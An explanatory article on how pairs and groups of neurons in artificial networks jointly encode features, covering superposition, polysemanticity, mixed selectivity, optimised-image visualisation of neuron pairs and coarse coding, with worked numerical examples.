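# Joint tuning of neurons: how two or more units together encode a feature

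## Neurons, tuning and features

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which outputs one number for every input the network receives. People who study the inside of trained networks often begin with a single neuron and look for the inputs that make it active. Some neurons respond to one kind of input, such as curves at a certain angle or text in French. Many others respond to several unrelated things, so the activity of one such neuron does not show which of them is present, though the activity of a second neuron may help identify it. Joint tuning is a descriptive phrase for how the responses of two or more neurons, taken together, vary with the input. Much of the relevant research uses other terms, such as distributed representation, population coding, feature synergy and neuron groups.

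### Activations and tuning curves

A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function:

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, w the list of weights, b the bias, σ the activation function and a the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through an example without a bias in *Neuron Interpretation*. The incoming values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is also the activation. Another neuron in the same toy layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is about −3.02 and its activation is zero.

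Tuning is how a neuron's activation varies across inputs. A tuning curve plots activation against one property of the input while the rest stays fixed. Many tuning curves in the brain are bell-shaped. *Understanding Neural Coding on Latent Manifolds by Sharing Features and Dividing Ensembles* (2022) shows the curves of 26 head-direction neurons, which fire according to which way an animal's head points. Once centred and rescaled, the curves have roughly the same shape. Engineers use this shape too. In *A Hetero-Associative Sequential Memory Model Utilizing Neuromorphic Signals* (2025), ten neurons represent the angle of a robot's joint. Neuron i has activation exp(−(φ − φᵢ)² / 2s²), where φ is the actual angle, φᵢ is the angle at which neuron i is most active, and s is the width of the curve.

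Suppose the width is 20° and a neuron prefers 90°. Its activation is 1 at 90° and 0.61 at both 70° and 110°, so a reading of 0.61 leaves two possible angles. A neighbour that prefers 110° has activation 0.14 at 70° and 1 at 110°, so the two readings together determine the angle.

Photographs and sentences have no single parameter that an experimenter can vary to trace a tuning curve. Feucht and Bau describe the usual substitutes, which are to search with an optimiser for the input that excites a neuron most, or to collect the dataset examples on which it is most active. Both methods sample the top of the tuning curve and give little information about moderate activations, which matter a good deal when two neurons are analysed together.

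### Two neurons as a plane

The activations of two neurons can be plotted on a plane, with one axis for each neuron, so that every input corresponds to a point. Each additional neuron adds an axis, and the space is called activation space for any number of neurons. The joint tuning of the two neurons is the map from an input x, now meaning the input to the whole network, to the point (a₁(x), a₂(x)).

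A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use. A more precise definition is hard to give, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weigh several in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat". Defining it as any property people can understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a network has found but chemists have not. They lean towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

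On their account, each feature f corresponds to a direction W_f in activation space, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, prefer regions to directions. When they scaled up all the activations in one layer of an image classifier, which leaves their direction unchanged, the classifier mislabelled a cougar as a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of magnitudes. Their regions are flat-sided cells within which the later layers act as one linear map plus a constant. This description is exact for ReLU networks, but Black and colleagues admit that the cells are far harder to reason about than directions.

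A readout is a rule that turns neurons' activations into a value for a feature. It may be implemented by the network's later layers or applied by an analyst. The literature has no standard definition of joint encoding, but a workable one is that two neurons jointly encode a feature when some readout g(a₁, a₂) recovers it better than any readout of a₁ alone or a₂ alone. *Self-Organised Factorial Encoding of a Toroidal Manifold* uses "joint encoding" differently, to describe units that each cover a small region of the space formed by two variables.

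In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each neuron's activation is 1 for any of its objects and 0 otherwise, a later neuron that adds A and B and fires only above 1.5 detects car wheels. When the five objects are equally common and appear one at a time, an active A indicates a car wheel with probability one third, but if B is also active, the object must be a car wheel. A photograph of a cat's ear next to a dumbbell would also activate both neurons, so the scheme depends on such coincidences being rare.

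Whether two neurons encode a feature better than one depends on how recovery is measured and which readouts are allowed. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measure recovery by R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. They consider a single unit with value f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU readout interprets positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂. It is wrong only when both features occur at once, so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when p is 0.05. The best linear readout never exceeds 0.5. An analyst who tried only linear readouts could therefore conclude that a feature needs two neurons when one neuron with a threshold would be nearly sufficient.

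The definition is also broad enough to include two noisy neurons with identical tuning, because averaging their responses cancels some of the noise. *Maximizing Information in Neuron Populations for Neuromorphic Spike Encoding* (2024) makes a finer distinction between redundant information, which both neurons carry, and synergistic information, which is available only when the two are considered together.

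The joint activity of two neurons contains more information than a direction, which is a single weighted sum of their activations, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same unweighted sum, although the first neuron is much more active than the second at one point and the two are equally active at the other. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that adding two neurons' activations can give something more interpretable than either neuron alone. That finding concerns only one direction in the plane of their joint activity and leaves the rest of the plane unexamined.

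A circuit consists of neurons in successive layers and the weights that connect them. A and B are a pair, while A, B and the later car-wheel neuron, with their connecting weights, form a small circuit. An analyst can map the joint tuning of A and B without looking at any later layer, but cannot tell from that map alone whether the network uses the joint tuning.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

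A neuron like A, which responds to several unrelated features, is polysemantic. Black and colleagues show two real examples. A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron in another classifier, ResNet50, that responds most strongly to lipstick and wild boars.

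Estimates of how many neurons have unrelated meanings depend on how one counts them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) listed the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text. For the two classes in a set of film reviews, the lists overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But a neuron that responds to film reviews of any kind would be on both lists, so the overlap probably overstates the number of neurons with unrelated meanings.

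In a purely linear layer, features need not align with individual neurons, because multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse changes the axes but not what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. They call the resulting axes a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. The layers of an image network have a privileged basis, and so do the MLP layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models. These MLP layers are wide layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, do not have a privileged basis.

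The best-known explanation for why features often fail to align with individual neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

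Shi and colleagues work through a three-feature case that shows why it matters that features are rarely present. The features' directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, reading along its direction gives t and reading along each of the other two gives −t/2. A ReLU sets this interference to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the point sits at the origin, so no readout can distinguish "all three" from "none".

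It is tempting to treat every polysemantic neuron as evidence of superposition, and that is a mistake. Take two features and two neurons, and rotate the feature directions 45° away from the axes:

a₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

a₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature without loss, whether or not the other is present. For this reason, Shi and colleagues do not call this superposition. Capacity, a quantity they credit to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), measures the difference. A feature's capacity is the share of a dimension it has to itself. For directions of length one, it is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every direction, including its own. In the rotated layout, each feature has capacity 1. In the 120° layout, each of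 the three features has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. Both layouts have a total capacity of 2 because there are two dimensions to share, and every neuron in both is polysemantic.

Polysemanticity also has causes unrelated to a shortage of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that random starting weights can assign two features to one neuron by chance and that training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are neurons to spare. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions the hypothesis that noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, produces redundant representations and polysemantic neurons. Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) observes that the inputs behind a neuron's supposedly separate meanings sometimes share a word form, as the two senses of "bank" do.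 The cause matters for joint tuning because reading two neurons together can completely undo a rotation, whereas under superposition even the best readout fails when too many features occur together.

### From single neurons to populations

For about a century, Black and colleagues write, the dominant view in neuroscience was the neuron doctrine, which holds that one understands a nervous system by understanding what its individual cells respond to. Its successes included the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, stated the view most sharply in 1972 in five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. The fourth says that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events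 about as complex as the events a word stands for. The fifth adds that rapid firing means high certainty that the pattern is present. Barlow thus allowed several neurons to be active at once, but each had its own meaning. David Marr, who also worked on vision, objected that even a complete description of the cells leaves out the theory of what the computation is for.

In population coding, individual neurons don't each need their own meaning. A value such as an angle is represented by the pattern of activity across many broadly tuned cells, which is called coarse coding when the tuning is wide and overlapping. Mixed selectivity extends this idea. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to Rigotti and colleagues, who studied the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared,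 then take either a recognition test or a recall test. The researchers added noise to the data from 237 neurons so that no neuron's average response differed between the two kinds of test. A decoder that used the whole population performed at chance early in a trial, but could still distinguish the tests increasingly well as the monkey had more to remember.

*Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) explains how a brain might benefit from neurons that respond to combinations of features. Suppose one neuron tracks whether a sound is loud, another tracks whether an image has high contrast, and the task is to respond when exactly one of the two is true. No weighted sum of these neurons with a threshold can do it. Adding a third neuron that responds to a linear blend of loudness and contrast does not help, because the four possible situations still lie in a flat plane. If the third neuron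 instead fires only when both are true, the four points form a tetrahedron, and the weighted sum of the firing rates, f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃, equals 1 only when exactly one of the two is true. The benefit is larger for more complex tasks. For two variables with ten values each, specialised neurons span at most 19 dimensions, while nonlinear mixtures can span 100. The drawback is that the activity of such a neuron, in the words of Fusi and colleagues, "doesn't mean anything by itself".

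Mixed selectivity overlaps only partly with polysemanticity, though Black and colleagues treat it as the neuroscientists' name for the same thing. Fusi and colleagues mean responses to combinations of variables that can't be predicted from the responses to each variable alone. A neuron that fires for lipstick and, separately, for wild boars need not have that property. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make decoding more reliable under noise, without assuming that the decoder is linear. Barlow's picture holds up best in primary sensory areas. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, which compares regions across the cortex, finds neurons that fall into distinct response types in only a few areas, all of them primary sensory.

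## Mapping how a pair of neurons responds

Researchers can map the joint tuning of two neurons only in part, because there are far more possible images or sentences than anyone could feed the network. They can record both activations over a dataset to see which combinations of values occur in practice. They can also construct inputs that drive the neurons towards chosen combinations, and this can produce combinations that never occur in the dataset.

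### Plotting both activations over a dataset

For a dataset plot, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and marks each one at the point (a₁, a₂). The cloud of points slopes upward if the neurons tend to be active together and downward if one tends to be active when the other is not. The correlation coefficient measures this tendency with a number between −1 and 1. It is the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations.

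Two neurons' responses may be strongly negatively correlated only because of the choice of images, even if both neurons can be active at once. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, imagine one neuron for pointed shapes and another for rounded ones. No image can make both positive if the network computes "pointed" as x and "rounded" as −x, but if it computes them separately, both could be positive, and the dataset may just lack images of things that are both pointed and rounded.

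Suppose that 45 out of 100 photographs activate only the first neuron, 45 activate only the second and 10 activate neither, with every activation either 0 or 1. Two networks that respond this way have the same correlation, −0.82, and identical plots, even if the neurons can fire together in only one of them. Adding ten photographs that activate both neurons changes the correlation only to −0.64. But even one such photograph puts a point in the upper right corner of the plot, which proves that the neurons can fire together, whereas an empty corner doesn't prove that they can't.

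Zero correlation is ambiguous too. Activations can be negative before a ReLU, so the data might fall equally often on (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The correlation is then zero, even though each neuron is at zero whenever the other is not. Plotting the two activations against each other shows this pattern as a cross.

The dataset also shapes the cloud in ways that have little to do with the network. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) plots a layer's responses by their angle in the plane of two neurons, using hand-picked pairs. One of its networks was trained on CIFAR, a set of small photographs in which ships are rarely out of the water and aeroplanes are mostly against the sky. On such data, a neuron tuned to ships and a neuron tuned to water would look closely matched, even if they would respond differently to a ship in a dry dock.

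Two neurons may also correlate because both go along with a third. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) addresses this problem for directions rather than neurons. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active directions from a large set. The method marks each direction i as active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fits a model borrowed from physics, the Ising model:

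p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of directions. The term hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j after allowing for all the other directions. If two directions have a coupling of 0.5 and no other influences, they are e, or about 2.7, times as likely to agree (both active or both inactive) as to disagree. Couplings indicate which units belong together better than raw correlations do. But they come from the same data, so we can't use them to determine what would happen on inputs that the dataset lacks.

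Co-activity is most useful for choosing what to study. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) comes with an interactive map of 32,000 concepts, each a direction in the image model DINOv2. The map can draw lines between concepts that are often active together, which helps because there are about 512 million possible pairs, far too many to inspect one by one. *NeurFlow* (2025) instead groups neurons by the kinds of visual features they share and defines a group's concept as the union of those features. This describes what the neurons in a group respond to, but not how strongly each responds to the same image.

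### Optimising one image for two neurons

A researcher can instead generate an image that activates a neuron. Starting from random noise, a program computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used this technique on InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They argued that it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in the data. The technique also lets a researcher ask how an image that excites one neuron would have to change to excite another.

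For a pair of neurons, the simplest target to maximise is the sum of their activations, a₁ + a₂. When Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they obtained a black-and-white mosaic. They also produced series of images between two neurons by maximising a weighted mixture, (1 − t)a₁ + t·a₂, with t running from 0 to 1. To line up objects across the series, they added a term that kept lower-layer activations similar from one image to the next, and had the images share part of their underlying description. Google Research's 2017 blog post announcing the work, *Feature Visualization*, shows one such series from a neuron for artistic patterns to one for lizard eyes.

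These pictures were a starting point, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions. A weighted sum is also limited as a map of a pair because it does not fix the ratio between the two activations. Suppose the network can produce any non-negative activations a₁ and a₂ whose sum is at most 1. The mixture is then largest at (1, 0) when t is below one half and at (0, 1) when t is above one half. The series would jump from one neuron to the other and miss every combination between them, even though the network can produce them all.

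Researchers still use sums for larger groups. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the neurons that contribute to a classifier's prediction and optimises an image to maximise their summed activation. To keep the image close to natural ones, it fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the light and dark bands at each frequency fall. The resulting image may represent the group well, but a few strongly active neurons can produce a high sum while the rest stay nearly inactive.

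### Sweeping through the combinations

Hamblin and colleagues set the ratio explicitly. They write the two activations as a vector y = (y₁, y₂) and describe a combination by an angle θ, measured from the first neuron's axis. At 0° the target is the first neuron alone, at 90° it is the second alone, and at 45° it is both in equal measure. Because they use activations from before the ReLU, the angle can run around the full circle, and 225° asks for both to be equally negative. The target direction is the vector of length one

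h = (cos θ, sin θ)

An obvious objective would be the cosine of the angle between y and h, which is 1 when the activations have exactly the desired ratio. But the cosine ignores size, so an image that barely moves either neuron can get a perfect score. The dot product y·h rewards size but tolerates the wrong ratio. Hamblin and colleagues therefore use an objective from earlier visualisation work that multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine:

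C(y, θ) = (y·h)ᵖ⁺¹ / (‖y‖ ‖h‖)ᵖ

Here ‖y‖ is the length of y. They set p = 4, so C is the dot product times the fourth power of the cosine. The effect is easy to see with a target of 45° and three possible results:

| Activations | Cosine | Dot product | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| (1.00, 0.00) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The cosine does not distinguish the first row from the third, and the dot product is highest for the second row, where the whole response comes from one neuron. Only C is highest for the strong, balanced response.

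The same activations also score very differently at different angles. For example, y = (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. At 45°, the dot product is 0.495 and the cosine is 0.990, so C = 0.495 × 0.990⁴ ≈ 0.475. At 0°, the dot product is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.6, so C = 0.3 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.039. Doubling both activations would double each score.

Hamblin and colleagues started with an ordinary dataset plot, running a sample of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through InceptionV1. They picked pairs of neurons whose correlation was the highest, the lowest or the closest to zero in their layer. They then optimised an image for each neuron separately and used the activation it reached as the unit of that neuron's axis. Finally, they maximised C for 60 angles, 6° apart, starting from five different noise samples at each angle, which produced 300 optimised images per pair.

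The plots show the responses to ImageNet as a grey cloud and, on the same plane, the best of the five attempts at each angle as a dot. Every second dot has its image beside it. A red loop around the origin shows the average score at each angle. The loop bulges outward at angles where the optimiser could produce the combination and falls towards the origin where it could not.

The most anti-correlated pair in conv2d2, an early layer, responds to gratings in opposite orientations. ImageNet photographs rarely excite both neurons, and the optimiser could barely do so either, so the loop collapses in the upper right quadrant, where both activations are positive. The other three quadrants look alike. The upper right is also the only quadrant in which both signals would pass through the ReLU to the next layer. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that the network learned to block this combination because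 it would cause errors in later layers, but they did not test this. In other anti-correlated pairs, the neurons also rarely fire together on photographs, but an optimised image can excite both, and the loop does not collapse. A correlation coefficient would not distinguish these pairs from the grating pair.

They also show two pairs whose activations are uncorrelated on ImageNet. In one pair, at the limit of what the optimiser reached, raising one activation lowers the other by the same amount, so the boundary follows |y₁| + |y₂| = 1 and an even mixture reaches only half of each maximum. The other pair has little trade-off, and its boundary is closer to |y₁|^q + |y₂|^q = 1 with a large q. If q were 8, for instance, an even mixture would reach about 92% of both maxima.

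Hamblin and colleagues presented this work as a poster in August 2024, with a short accompanying paper. The paper covers a handful of pairs, chosen mostly for extreme correlations, so it shows that these different shapes exist in one network but not how common each is. A survey would take a lot of computation, since one layer of InceptionV1 has 528 channels, which form 139,128 pairs, and 300 images for each pair would come to nearly 42 million.

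An image that excites both neurons proves that such an input exists, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists. The optimiser improves an image step by step and may get stuck, and five starting points are not many. For the gratings, one could check directly by laying one over the other and measuring both activations, but the paper does not report doing this.

### Whether optimised images can mislead

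An image may excite a neuron for reasons that never arise in photographs. When Olah and colleagues put no constraint on the pixels, they got noise and fine repetitive patterns that the network responds to strongly. They got recognisable pictures by penalising fine detail, by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at each step, or by using a learned model of what real images look like. Each method adds its own assumptions. Penalising fine detail also suppresses genuine edges, and using a learned model makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the model.

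Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes even good-looking optimised images as it processes photographs. They optimised images for the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". They then compared the activations that these images produced in every earlier layer with those that photographs produced. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that an optimised cat was about as similar to a photographed cat in those layers as a photographed pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. They also altered networks so that visualisations show arbitrary patterns while behaviour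 on photographs hardly changes.

Hamblin and colleagues worked on the same network, so the finding is directly relevant to their plots, but it doesn't fully apply to them. Geirhos and colleagues tested only last-layer units, because hidden units have no known correct answer to compare against. An image optimised for a neuron in conv2d2 passes through very few layers before it reaches that neuron, so it has less opportunity to activate the neuron through an unnatural route.

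The objection also weakens some of the pair findings more than others. When an optimiser makes two neurons fire together, it may have found a strange pattern that no photograph would contain, so the result is weak evidence about natural images. A failure to make them fire together, as with the gratings, is stronger evidence because the optimiser was free to use such patterns and still did not succeed.

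A further difficulty is that optimised images can push activations well beyond their normal range. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimised images to activate a sparse-autoencoder direction in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The direction's activation never exceeded 3 to 4 in normal operation, but the optimised images mostly drove it to between 7 and 8, and one reached 10.6. If a plot's axes ended at the optimised maximum, the natural responses of such a unit would occupy half of its axis or less. Two neurons might compete only at activations above the range that the network normally uses.

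Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing the inputs at which a unit is most and least active, and its activations there, is not enough to predict its response to other inputs, even if the unit is known to be convex. Prediction is guaranteed only for very simple units, such as a linear function of a single number. The 60 angles of a pair plot give many more than two extreme points, but these points trace only the outer boundary of the pair's responses, and dataset examples are still needed to map the interior.

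Photographs can make up for some of the limits of optimised images. They show moderate responses as well as strong ones, and they can correct a wrong guess about what a neuron detects. In one case from Olah and colleagues, a single optimised image suggested a neuron for the tops of dogs' heads. Several deliberately varied optimised images pointed to fur instead, and the dataset examples broadly agreed, though they included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside dataset examples, which can also mislead. Photographs cannot show a combination that nobody has photographed, which was the original reason for synthesising images.

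Several newer methods combine optimisation with real images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts with a real photograph instead of noise and alters it to strengthen a chosen feature. The network reportedly processes the altered images much as it does natural ones. For a pair, one could start from a photograph that excites the first neuron and see what must change for the second to respond. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until the distribution of activations in earlier layers matches that of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a pair, it would need reference images that contain the combination, so it would be of little help where none exist.

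Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, sample from natural images reweighted by activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

p(x) is how probable the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation under study and β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 1, increasing the activation by 2 multiplies the extra weight by e², or about 7.4. A diffusion model approximates p. This method avoids a bias of dataset search, where most images above a cut-off are only just above it. A small change in the cut-off can therefore change what a unit appears to mean. Zhou and colleagues tested 100 directions in the image model DINOv3. Four raters scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for optimisation with fixed frequency strengths. The scores measure how clear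 the images are to people, not how accurately they describe the unit.

In the formula, s could be Hamblin and colleagues' score C for a pair of neurons at a chosen angle instead of a single activation, although Zhou and colleagues did not try this. The original ambiguity would then return, because p gives little weight to any combination that is rare in nature, whether or not the network can represent it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that matter for how the network works.

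## Adding neurons that share one meaning

The simplest way to read two neurons together is to add their activations, as in the car-wheel example from the first section. The response they share then counts twice in the sum, while their other responses each count once.

### Strengthening the shared response

Suppose now that neuron A has an activation of 1.0 for cats and 0.9 for cars, and neuron B has 1.0 for cats and 0.9 for horses. Neither is much use alone as a cat detector, since a slightly unusual car could easily excite A more than a typical cat does. Adding the two activations widens the gap between cats and the next-best object from 0.1 to 1.1:

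| Picture | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Car | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car and horse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A threshold of 1.5 on the sum accepts the cat and rejects a car or a horse alone. It fails when a car and a horse appear together, because their sum is 1.8. Raising the threshold to 1.9 would fix this error but again leave a margin of only 0.1. Adding a third neuron, C, that responds at 1.0 to cats and 0.9 to ships works better. A cat then produces 3.0, while a car with a horse still produces 1.8. Only a picture with a car, a horse and a ship comes close, at 2.7.

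Requiring a second neuron to fire can remove most of the first one's false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 inputs contain a feature, and that each of two neurons fires on those 50 and on 150 others. Each neuron's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 50 out of 200, or 25%. If the two neurons' false alarms are independent, they overlap on about 150 × 150 / 9,950 ≈ 2.3 inputs. Both neurons then fire on about 52 inputs, 50 of which contain the feature, so requiring both raises precision to about 96%. Requiring a third such neuron as well would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.03.

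Most of this gain depends on the false alarms being independent. If the neurons shared 75 of their 150 false alarms, both would fire on 125 inputs and precision would reach only 40%. The example also assumes that neither neuron misses the feature. If each fired on only 40 of the 50 inputs and their misses were independent, both would fire on 32 of them. Summing the activations is also slightly different from requiring both neurons to fire, because one very strong activation can exceed the threshold by itself.

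### Coarse coding

Broadly tuned units can also work together to locate a value finely. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, worked out how the precision of such a coarse code depends on the number of units and the breadth of their tuning. They considered a dot in a plane and binary units, each of which is on when the dot lies inside its circular zone. The zones overlap and have the same radius and randomly placed centres.

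Accuracy, in their definition, is the number of different activity patterns that occur as the dot moves a fixed distance along a straight line. The pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it, so larger zones produce more crossings. With n units of radius r, accuracy is proportional to n·r. In a space with k dimensions, the centres that lie close enough to the line fill a cylinder whose cross-section grows as r^(k−1), which gives

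accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

For example, suppose 100 units encode the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. If each unit covered its own cell of a 10 × 10 grid, a dot crossing the square would produce 10 patterns. If the units instead cover circular zones of radius 0.1, the dot passes through about 20 zones and crosses about 40 edges (ignoring the borders of the square), changing the pattern each time. With a radius of 0.2, it crosses about 80. Each unit alone now locates the dot less precisely, but about 13 units are on at any moment, and the dot must lie in the small region where all their zones overlap. A later unit could detect that region by adding those 13 activations and firing only when nearly all of them are on.

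The advantage grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a short edge in three-dimensional space, whose position, orientation and other properties take six numbers to specify. Doubling the radius then improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. In one dimension the factor is 2⁰, or 1, so coarse coding does not help, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. In a two-dimensional example from the same slides, cells three times as wide cover the plane with a ninth as many units. Three overlapping arrays of these cells restore the original precision, so the total number of units falls by a factor of three. The joint-angle neurons in the first section represent only one dimension, but their activations are graded, and this analysis covers only units that are either on or off.

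A scheme with fewer units would use 50 for the horizontal position and 50 for the vertical one. This locates a single dot to one part in 50 along each side. But two dots activate two units in each group, and the active units don't show which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Units with two-dimensional zones avoid it as long as the dots are far enough apart.

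Coarse coding also fails when dots crowd together, because each zone then contains several dots and many different arrangements turn on the same units. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that a zone's diameter should roughly equal the distance between dots that are present at once, so zones of radius 0.2 would suit dots about 0.4 apart. The car and the horse cause the same kind of failure on a smaller scale, because two features that are present together activate a set of neurons that normally indicates a third.

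Neighbouring dots activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have nearly the same effect on any later unit that adds those activations. This is useful if the correct response changes gradually across the plane, but it makes it harder to produce very different responses to two neighbouring positions.

Hinton and colleagues extend the idea from zones to sets of separate items, which is closer to the neurons in a trained network. In their example, a network looks up the meaning of a written word. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of w words and supports every element of meaning that any of those words has. An element turns on only if all u active middle units support it. If a proportion p of words have a given element, the chance that it turns on by mistake is

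f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

When each set contains five words and 1% of words have the element, this mistake occurs 3.9% of the time with one active unit, 0.16% with two and about once in ten million times with five. If 20% of words have the element, it still occurs 7% of the time with five units. Adding broadly tuned units therefore works best for rare features, which superposition also handles best.

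They also trained a small network with 20 middle units to produce the meanings of 20 words, and it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit caused occasional errors on several words rather than complete failure on one. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

### Trying every pair in a layer

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for helpful sums of neurons in a trained image classifier by trying every pair in one layer. There were too many pairs to inspect by eye, so they first needed an automatic measure of how interpretable a neuron or a sum is.

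Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index (II) is the average similarity between the five images in a dataset that most strongly activate a neuron. A neuron whose top five images are all close-ups of grass therefore scores higher than one whose top five mix grass and lorries. Their main similarity measure, LPIPS, runs two images through another image network and compares the responses in several of its layers. They also tried comparing the images' average colour and checking whether the images have the same class label.

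To check LPIPS against human judgement, Klindt and colleagues used data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a program make the same choice by picking the new image most similar, by LPIPS, to any of the nine strong ones. In the early layers of a ResNet50, the program's agreement with the participants reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Klindt and colleagues call this a good first proxy. Agreement was lower in later layers, so they restricted most of the analysis to an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of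 CIFAR-10.

For each pair, they rescaled both neurons' activations to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that neither would dominate, and added them. They then defined

Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

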